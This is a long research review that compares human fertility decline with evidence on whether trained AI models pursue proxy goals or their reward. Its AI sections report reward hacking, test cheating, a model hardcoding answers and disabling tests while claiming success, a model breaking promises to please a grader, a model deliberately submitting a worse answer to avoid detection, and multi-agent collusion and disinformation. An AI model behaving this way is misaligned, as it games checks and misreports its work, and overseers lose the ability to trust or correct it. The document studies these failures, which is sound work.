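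Even a small bias in advice could be enough to shift the norm. Suppose relatives advise having 0.1 children more than the current norm, everyone else advises 0.1 fewer, and the norm moves each year to the average of the advice people hear. If 70% of the advice comes from relatives, the norm rises by 0.04 children a year until costs hold it back. If only 30% does, the norm falls by 0.04 a year, or two children in fifty years.

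In *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) tested whether the bias exists by giving 379 women one of 16 stories about a childless woman who asks an older woman whether to have a baby. The older woman was her mother in half the stories and a friend in the other half. Participants wrote the older woman's reply and then gave their own opinion. Those who had written as the mother were more likely to favour the choice that would serve reproductive success, including when that meant waiting. The participants were mostly British volunteers, including listeners to a BBC radio programme for women, and they were imagining a conversation. The experiment supports the assumption behind the hypothesis but provides little evidence about how much real advice changes the number of children people have.

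Mathews and Sear (2013), in *Does the kin orientation of a British woman's social network influence her entry into motherhood?*, looked at actual births, using a panel survey that asked British women every two years from 1992 to name their three closest associates outside the household. Childless women who named more relatives were more likely to have a first baby between 9 and 27 months later. This held at every age from 16 to 40 and after allowing for social class and several other differences. Encouragement or free childcare might explain the result, and the study could not clearly separate the two. Women who were planning a baby may also have grown closer to their families beforehand. An earlier first birth does not necessarily mean a larger family.

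Other findings fit the hypothesis less well. A Norwegian study that Mathews and Sear cite found that women were less likely to have a first child if their mothers lived nearby, though it did not control for whether the women had partners. Sear and Coall (2011), in *How much does family matter?*, found that relatives help children survive and thrive both before and after birth rates fall, but that the relatives who matter vary from place to place.

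Colleran and colleagues studied neighbours as well as relatives, surveying 1,995 women in 22 communities in a farming area of Poland, where women past childbearing age had 3.81 children on average. The communities were close together, shared a religion and had similar economies. Women with better educated neighbours had fewer children even after the analysis allowed for their own education, which suggests that they didn't choose family size only according to their own circumstances. An increase of one standard deviation in a woman's own education went with 13% fewer children, and an increase of one standard deviation in her community's average education went with 18% fewer, though a standard deviation may be a different number of school years in the two cases. After these adjustments, the model predicted 3.25 children for women in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

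Less educated women accounted for the difference between communities. They had fewer children where more of their neighbours had been to university, and their friends and contacts there were also better educated. The share of relatives among a woman's contacts did not change with her community's education, so a loss of contact with kin does not explain the effect in these villages. But the study compared the communities at only one point in time. Women who wanted small families may have moved to the better-educated places, or those places may have had better schools and jobs, which would make each child more expensive for everyone.

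Television offers a cleaner test, because a broadcast can change what people see without changing what a child costs. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied Brazil, where the network Globo reached different areas in different years. In 115 of Globo's soap operas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. In census data, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5%, once her area could receive Globo. The effect was strongest among poorer women. The study compared each area with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences between areas as the cause, but not other changes that arrived at the same time as the signal.

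### How much each explanation accounts for

Nobody has measured the whole gap between actual family sizes and those that would maximise fitness. In the Swedish data, fitness was still rising at the largest family sizes, so we can't say what the best number would have been. The Polish villages give a sense of how large the gap is. Older women there averaged 3.81 children, compared with 2.16 for Polish women born in 1949, and few of the villages' young children died. If the villagers' children reproduced as much as other people's, the average Polish woman born in 1949 fell short of what was feasible by at least 1.65 children.

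Falling child mortality explains much of the drop in births but may not explain any loss of fitness. Suppose families once had five births and lost a third of their children, leaving 3.3 survivors. With 2% mortality, 3.4 births would produce the same number. If couples now have 1.7, mortality accounts for about half of the fall from five. The other half is a real reduction in surviving children, and only that half needs to be explained by costs, norms or technology.

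Modern contraceptives explain little of the early decline in European birth rates. They probably explain more of the later fall below two children per woman, by preventing unplanned births, but none of these studies measures how much. Brazil's fertility rate roughly halved between 1970 and 1991, so the 5% reduction attributed to soap operas is about a tenth of the total decline. But that figure covers only one network, and people may have learned about small families in many other ways.

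In Poland, the predicted difference between the most and least educated communities is about 1.6 children, almost as large as the whole gap between the villages and the country. This is the most that local education could explain there, and it includes the effects of both norms and costs, which are hard to separate even in principle. A woman who has two children because the village teacher has two may be copying someone she admires, or may have learned from the teacher what a good education requires. Colleran points out that schooling both raises the cost of a child and exposes people to new ideas. What counts as an adequate upbringing is also partly a norm. Newson and colleagues give the example of a couple with a three-bedroom home who stop at two children because they believe each child needs its own room.

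In this case, learning dynamics and social feedback probably depend on each other. Parents' evolved drives shape how they respond to costs, and other parents help set those costs. If one family pays for extra tuition, its neighbours may feel they have to do the same, and all of them can afford fewer children.

### Whether selection will reverse the fall

If people with large families pass on whatever made them want those families, small families should eventually become rarer. The effect on genes is probably slow. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) estimated from the DNA of about 6,800 Dutch and British women that common gene variants account for roughly 10% of the differences in how many children women have. The expected change per generation from selection is

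$$\Delta = \frac{h^2\,V}{m}$$

where $m$ is the average number of children, $V$ is its variance and $h^2$ is the share of that variance that comes from inherited genetic differences. If the average and the variance are both 1.6 and $h^2$ is 10%, family size rises by 0.1 children per generation. It would take five generations, or about 150 years, to get back to 2.1. Brazil's rate fell by almost three children in about twenty years, so a change in norms or costs could easily swamp this. The genes that matter may also change with the conditions, because a gene that led to large families among farmers need not do so among office workers.

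These genes may have nothing to do with wanting children. Goodman and colleagues say that selection for having a first child earlier is one of the most consistent findings about modern populations. A gene could lead to earlier births by making people keen to become parents, but also by making them leave school sooner or forget to use contraception. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that gene variants linked to longer schooling have slowly become rarer among Icelanders. Schooling affects when people have children and how many they have, but selection on it would produce people who cared about fitness only if the variants also changed what people wanted.

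Having children earlier is an advantage only if the population is growing or if it leads to more births in total. Otherwise, in a shrinking population, it speeds up the decline. If each generation is 10% smaller than the last, a lineage with 25-year generations will shrink to 53% of its original size after 150 years, while one with 30-year generations will shrink to 59%. In the Uppsala study, less well-off lineages had their children sooner but did not have more of them in the long run.

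The practice of having large families can spread faster through culture than through genes. Colleran mentions the Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, a group that includes the Amish. They keep largely to themselves and have often had high birth rates within a low-fertility society. Whether such groups become the majority depends on how many of their children stay. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that averages six children, while everyone else averages 1.7, and those who leave the group adopt the majority's family size.

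| Children who stay in the group | Group's eventual share of the population | Eventual average family size |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 79% | 5.1 |
| 40% | 16% | 2.4 |
| 25% | Close to 0% | 1.7 |

In the top row, the group makes up half the population after about seven generations. In the bottom row, it shrinks despite having six children per family, because too few of those children stay in the group.

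A more detailed model by Martin Kolk and colleagues, which Colleran describes, reaches a similar result. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences about family size, those who prefer large families inevitably come to dominate. Low fertility can last only if society keeps producing new ways of life that draw people away from their parents' habits. Modern societies have done this for several generations, but nobody knows whether they can keep drawing away the descendants of people who resisted every earlier new way of life.

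## Evidence on whether trained models care about what training rewards

The evidence from birth rates covers one species with one evolutionary history. Researchers can train an AI model many times, change one thing and see how its behaviour changes, so models offer a more direct test of the claim that training instils proxy goals. A trained model might care about a proxy, the goal its developers intended, or the score itself. Models with these different goals would behave differently only in situations that separate the score, the intended task and the cues that used to accompany them.

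| What changes | Model with a proxy goal | Model with the intended goal | Model that cares about the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewarded object moves from its usual place | Goes to the usual place | Goes to the object | Goes to the object, if it knows that the object brings reward |
| The grader accepts a trick | Uses the trick only if it resembles something that training reinforced | Does the task | Uses the trick |
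| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | Switches to what it thinks the grader rewards |

In the first row, the intended goal and the score lead to the same choice, as they did in the best-known early experiments. Such experiments can reveal a proxy goal, but when a model passes, we can't tell whether it cares about the task or the score.

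### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to dodge enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

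The rate at which the agent gets the coin understates this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even this small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. One attempted fix raised the success rate to 65.42%.

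Varying the training levels was a simpler remedy. The more often researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. This supports the critics' point that developers can correct a failure once they see it.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) describes experiments in which the agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after it had already gone wrong, probably because that state did not represent the coin at all. The agent was therefore in much the same position as early humans, who had no concept of fitness.

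In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) later studied how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's goals. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to seek one object and then a different one. Brown and Young then gave each agent choices between two objects, using 276 pairs, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

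Nothing in training determined what an agent should do with such a choice, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and could use these scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second and interfered with learning new ones. For example, an agent that learned to seek red crosses and then red rings would value redness more and rings less than if it had trained only on red rings.

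This resembles Yudkowsky's account of how human reasoning came to serve older desires instead of replacing them. But Brown and Young could also predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history with a model of only a few variables, so at least in simple mazes, learned goals are far from "practically impossible to predict".

### Exploits that spread to other behaviour

Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models can find ways to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, coding tasks usually come with automated tests, and a model can sometimes pass them by making its program exit early with a success code.

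In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated situations. The researchers told some models about the exploits in a prompt and trained others on invented documents describing the exploits. They then used reinforcement learning to reward any solution that passed the tests.

The model misbehaved less elsewhere when the training prompt described the exploits as permitted, a method known as inoculation prompting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects. The algorithm rewarded the same exploits with or without permission, so what the model learned seems to have depended on whether it was breaking a rule at the time. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever the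 model was computing when the reward arrived. Neither a narrow habit of exploiting tests nor a simple desire for a high score would explain why the misbehaviour spread.

Learning to cheat does not reliably lead to wider misbehaviour, however. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. Most runs produced reward hacking, but misbehaviour elsewhere was inconsistent. One of their worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. It framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, which accounted for 10.8 of those 12.8 percentage points.

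In one version of the experiment, the largest model misbehaved less than before. Two of the four models misbehaved more after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, so the descriptions of cheating may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Inoculation prompts, which give the model permission to hack, also had unclear effects, and models trained with them had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two of the tests. Anthropic's original finding may therefore depend on features of its models or training that outsiders can't reproduce.

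### Cheating after training has ended

Models also exploit tests when no reward will follow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, so the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

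| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a reliable measure of what Sol can do. Discarding the attempts didn't produce a reliable figure, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

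METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a model that cares only about the task as its designers meant it. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may reflect how they interpret the rules.

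In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist reports almost the opposite experience with the same model, saying that Sol does not cheat at all in his routine use. One reader suggests that the difference depends on how long a model works alone. The reader describes telling coding models to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and returning hours later to a report of success. The model had switched off 15 tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the code.

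These are anecdotes, but they fit METR's results if models are more likely to cheat on long, unattended tasks with a clear measure of success. Such tasks resemble the ones developers use in reinforcement learning. A model might cheat on them because it cares about its score and suspects a grader is present, or it might cheat out of habit without caring about its score.

### A concept of the grader

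Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models have a concept of what training rewards, and some use it more as training goes on. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on a training run from the development of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Although the training itself included no alignment tests, the share of such tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run.

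In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined this run more closely. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the situation described to the model. Metagaming increased in tests of both ability and alignment. In one test, it rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its files more often for a grader it assumed was there.

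A model's written reasoning may not show that it is thinking about a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

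A model that thinks about its grader doesn't necessarily care about the grader's verdict. In one of the o3 tests, the model reasoned more and more about what would earn reward over the run, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. OpenAI also observed very little successful reward hacking in training over the same period. The model may have been uncertain about what the graders would reward, or its conclusions about them may have had little effect on its actions.

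Safety training then had uneven effects. Between the end of this run and the released version of o3, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test where the model could falsify records, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the first test's results improved because the model had better motives or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

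### Changing what the model believes about the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model drops a behaviour once it believes the behaviour no longer earns reward, by changing what the model believed its grader rewarded.

The researchers could not rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information, so a model could not copy the behaviour.

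A model taught that graders like a certain style might infer that users like it too, so the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

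| What guides the model | Breaks its promise when the grader wants completion and leadership wants honesty | Breaks its promise when the preferences are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of finishing tasks | Often | Often |
| What leadership wants | Rarely | Often |
| What the grader rewards | Often | Rarely |
| Early copy of o3 (measured) | 40% | 24% |
| Late copy of o3 (measured) | 87% | 9% |

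The late copy matches the third row closely. We can compare the two copies by asking how much the reversal changed the odds of a broken promise. For the late copy, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68$$

and for the early copy it is about 2. The late copy already broke its promise at a rate near 87% before it learned anything from the documents. So the documents did not teach it to lie for the grader's sake. It mostly stopped lying when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership now wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, gave the same pattern.

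Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, four copies of o3 from successive stages of training followed the grader's preferences increasingly often. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed much less change, so the trend was not just due to later copies learning better from documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

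To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified which of the three a version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so memorised tricks would not explain the increase.

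The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. The copies of o3 had received no safety training, so the 87% figure does not apply to the model OpenAI released.

### A habit, a reading of the instructions or a goal

Even a model that reliably exploits graders may not care about its score. Nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". One of his examples of a reflex is Claude Opus exaggerating its success. He finds it easy to get Opus to accept that he dislikes this, but nearly impossible to get it to stop. If the model were trying to please him, or even to fool a judge into thinking he was pleased, learning that he dislikes the exaggeration should have changed its behaviour.

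He accepts that the experiment by Højmark and colleagues shows some models adapting to what they think a grader wants, but claims that much everyday misbehaviour has a different cause. One of his readers doubts that the line between reflexes and the pursuit of a goal will stay clear, because more varied training could make the reflexes sensitive to more features of a situation. A large enough collection of sophisticated reflexes would be hard to tell from a goal.

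Blocking a model's usual exploit is one way to test whether it cheats out of habit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models trained with a flawed coding test began to reason about the test before they regularly exploited it. When researchers blocked some exploits, the models turned to the ones that remained. When an accurate reward suppressed the cheating, the cheating quickly returned after researchers restored the flawed reward. This behavior looks more like a goal than a single habit, but a model could also have learned a separate habit for each exploit.

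The model may instead have misunderstood its instructions. Redwood Research describes an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but thinks users want whatever training rewards. Such an AI would act much like a reward-seeker until someone convinced it otherwise. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests whether clearer instructions change the model's behavior. It tells the model directly what number to produce, but also hints that an odd number will earn the reward instead.

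The late copy of o3 followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released model. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It still sometimes followed the hint when they told it that this would be misaligned, or warned it that people would review its reasoning whenever it did so. In some cases it dismissed the warning as a bluff. Confusion about the instructions therefore probably does not explain every case.

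A model might also pursue reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate this from wanting reward for its own sake, since both lead a model to follow the grader. One commenter on the odd-number test argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not cheat so openly. The test's author replies that the model had little reason to hide, because nothing in training had yet punished it for looking misaligned and it could have expected OpenAI to release it anyway.

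Mallen's proposed honest tests could in principle settle this by offering the model reward in exchange for being withdrawn. In the odd-number test, however, almost any mention of reward reportedly led the late copy to reason at length about what the testers really wanted, and this reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

In another case, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Højmark and colleagues cite, the model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest mark on that task would have submitted the correct answers. This one may have wanted to avoid detection, or may have expected to lose the whole mark if caught.

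### How the competing predictions fare

CoinRun fits the evolutionary prediction well. The agent acquired a simple local goal that had always accompanied reward, and it had no concept of what its trainers wanted. The late copy of o3 fits much less well, because further training made its behaviour depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded. Early humans without a concept of fitness could not have changed in this way, however long selection continued. Yudkowsky's claim that the first successful solutions will not have the training objective as their goal may still be true of early copies of the model.

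That weakens the analogy as a prediction about which goals a model will have, but not the warning people draw from it. A model that breaks a promise because the grader rewards doing so is closer to caring about its training objective than most people are to caring about fitness, but it is still misaligned with its developers. The problem in that case is less inner misalignment than the gap between what the developers rewarded and what they wanted.

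Pope and Barnett expected direct training on varied data to shape a model more closely than selection shaped people. The o3 results are compatible with this, but they give less support to the hope that closer shaping will produce the intended values. In the promise test, the grader's criteria differed from what OpenAI's leadership wanted, and more training on abilities made the model follow the grader's criteria.

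Neither side's general prediction therefore fits these experiments well. The results agree better with Turner's revised view that the outcome depends on what a model is thinking about when it receives reward. When a model often reasons about graders, training has many opportunities to strengthen a concern with them. But nobody has shown that this reasoning caused the late copy's sensitivity to the grader, and the two could have developed together.

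Højmark and colleagues' method could also help explain why the released o3 falsifies records less often after safety training. If the only reason is that it now expects graders to reward honesty, documents describing a grader that rewards falsification should bring back much of the old behaviour. If it has come to care about honesty, the documents should make little difference.

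## Evidence from groups of interacting AI systems

The experiments on o3 and similar models tested one model at a time, so they could not show whether a group behaves differently from its members. If a thousand copies of a model misbehave together, each might have done the same alone, so experiments on groups also need to test the model by itself. They should also establish whether the model's weights changed or only the text it was working from, because clearing that text can undo the second kind of change.

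"Misalignment" has more than one meaning in this research. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes between behaviour that departs from a target set in advance and behaviour that turns out to harm people. In some group experiments, the word has a third meaning, only that the group reached a result its members would not otherwise favour.

### Conformity with fixed weights

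In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 copies of a language model. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' opinions, and asked it to support one of two opinions. The agent had no memory and could not see its own earlier answer, and its weights never changed. The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from immigration policy to cats versus dogs.

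In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved towards the first. When 70% of the agents started with the second, some groups moved to the first and others became nearly unanimous for the second. When 90% started with the second, almost every group stayed with it. De Marzo and colleagues call it collective misalignment when a group gets stuck on one option although its members lean towards the other. The term applies regardless of which option is better.

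A single formula described nearly all the models and opinions. Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The chance that the next agent picks the first opinion is

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big\}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority and $h$ measures their own bias towards the first opinion. (The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.) Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. A group can stay stuck on the opinion its members disfavour only if $\beta$ is above 1 and

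$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 2$ this limit is about 0.27. The table applies the formula to one bias below the limit and one above it.

| Agents now holding the disfavoured opinion | Chance the next agent picks it, bias 0.2 | Chance the next agent picks it, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 70% | 69% | 60% |
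| 80% | 83% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |
| 95% | 94% | 92% |

With the weaker bias, a group that starts at 80% drifts up to about 94% and stays there, while a group that starts below about 71% recovers. With the stronger bias, the chance is always lower than the current share, so the group recovers wherever it starts. A modest difference in individual bias therefore determines whether a group can get stuck.

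More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups of Gemma agents could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the theory by starting groups with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The theory correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would recover.

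A researcher could produce the same conformity without a group by showing one agent an invented list of opinions, and De Marzo and colleagues suggest that attackers might do this. Interaction makes the conformity last, because each agent's answer becomes part of the list that the next agent sees. In one test, a group of 50 agents switched sides after the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and it did not switch back when the researchers removed them. On renewable energy, where Gemma's own bias is stronger, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

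These reversals all needed a lopsided start or an outside push, so the study explains how a group can stay on an opinion its members disfavour, but not how it would get there unaided. The prompt also gave the agents no facts, task or consequences, so they had no reason to resist the majority. A model that goes along with the majority on tea versus coffee might still refuse to join it in breaking a safety rule.

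### Group size and the limits of testing one agent

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found reversals that occurred without intervention. Their agents play a naming game in which two agents meet at random and each says one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Nobody tells the agents to agree as a group, but nearly all the groups end up using a single word.

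The researchers compared each model's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word its group settled on. They tested four models on eleven word pairs that earlier work had found sensitive to bias. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes created a preference where none had existed, sometimes strengthened an initial preference, and sometimes reversed it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

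Larger groups gave more predictable results. GPT-4o started neutral between "White" and "African". As Flint and colleagues increased the group size, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A simplified example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose agents start with word A 55% of the time and word B otherwise. When two agents match, neither switches. When they differ, the one that said A switches 60% of the time and the one that said B switches 30% of the time. Two agents who keep meeting will settle on B about 59% of the time. In a very large group, where chance averages out, B always wins because A loses more supporters through mismatches than it gains.

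In this example, B wins because of how agents react to a mismatch, which their first choice does not reveal. The same applies to the real models. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in any of 1,365 memory states, and the test of individual preference covers only the state with no memories. Flint and colleagues also measured each model's choices in all the other states and used these measurements to simulate the groups. The group results therefore follow from the behaviour of a single model, if it is tested in every situation a group can create. Interaction here put the model in new situations but did not change how it responded to them.

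The choice of words may also be weak evidence of the models' own preferences, because the prompt asked each model to predict what "Player 1" would do in the game, partly to avoid triggering its safety training.

### Rewards remembered in the prompt

An agent can also change its behaviour by reading a record of which actions were rewarded. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested this in single agents and in groups. They first trained some models to behave in a preferred way. During the tests, they kept the weights fixed and added each round's choices and rewards to the prompt.

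The single-agent test used mathematics problems. An agent lost 0.7 points if it used a coding tool and 0.2 if it reasoned without one. It earned 1.2 points for solving an easy problem and 5 for a hard one. Han and colleagues gave agents up to five easy problems, which rarely required the tool, and then tested them on hard ones. One small model, trained beforehand to use the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems when it had seen no easy ones first and on 17.2% after five easy ones. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

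The drift therefore did not require other agents. Han and colleagues describe it as a move towards self-interested behaviour, but it lowered the agent's score under their own scoring system. Using the tool less saved the agent about 0.2 points per hard problem, but the extra mistakes lost it about 0.7. The agent seems to have applied a lesson from easy problems to hard ones, where it did not hold.

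In the group test, eight agents each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%; otherwise, it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded initially. Two methods of training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% and 35.7%. Each percentage is probably based on 56 choices, from eight players in each of seven versions of the game.

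Over three rounds, collusion rose when success required two or four colluders and fell when it required six or all eight. In one run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. Some agents that had been cautious in the first round cited the earlier success when they changed their minds.

Whether collusion was profitable depended on the other agents. With a threshold of four, an agent gains on average by colluding if the chance that at least three of the other seven will join in is above 50%. Assuming the others decide independently, that chance is 87% if each colludes 57.1% of the time and 48% if each does so 35.7% of the time. Agents that wanted only to increase their capital would therefore have had good reason to collude in the first case, but almost none in the second until they saw others succeed.

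This is social feedback, because early colluders changed the other agents' incentives. But Han and colleagues did not measure how much the feedback contributed. They could have done so by letting one agent adapt while the other seven kept colluding at their first-round rate.

Trained behavior eroded less in a bargaining test where eight agents negotiated a number, with some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. Agents abandoned their side more often when they were heavily outnumbered. An untrained model did so more as the rounds went on, but a version trained to keep to its role violated it at a consistently low rate over six rounds. Exposure to a majority therefore does not always weaken the effects of training.

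### Training on an audience's approval

In all these experiments, clearing the prompt would have restored the original behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead used an audience's reactions to change the weights of two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies.

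For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages and the simulated audience chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with comments.

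| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

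Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and content, but Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 29%. Training on the winning messages alone produced the same pattern. Some of the misstatements were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another changed a reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

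The increases look larger as percentages than as counts. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% after training on winning messages alone, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen. Its social media disinformation nearly tripled, which is too large a change to dismiss as a few extra cases. A human check of 100 messages mostly supported GPT-4o's judgements, but GPT-4o missed some messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

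El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but the dynamics of learning from approval are enough to explain it. During training, the model learned from an audience's choices between pairs of competing messages. Both messages came from the model itself, so no rival was learning to exaggerate in response to its exaggerations. The audience followed fixed biographies, so customers didn't become more or less trusting.

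Approval may not explain all of the increase in misrepresentation. After training on winning sales pitches, Qwen beat its untrained version only 50.08% of the time, but its misrepresentation rose by 57%. If false claims had spread because they won customers, we would expect a bigger gain in sales. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harm in eight of the ten combinations, but each correlation uses only three data points, the untrained model and its two trained versions. Some of the increase may come from training a model further on its own writing.

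Four versions of the experiment could separate these causes.

| How the researchers choose what to train on | What it would add to the version above it |
|---|---|
| Keep one of the two messages at random | Nothing: this measures the effect of further training on the model's own writing |
| The audience rates each message separately | Approval |
| The audience compares the message with one from a rival that never changes | Competition with a fixed opponent |
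| The audience compares the message with one from a rival that is also learning | Feedback between competitors |

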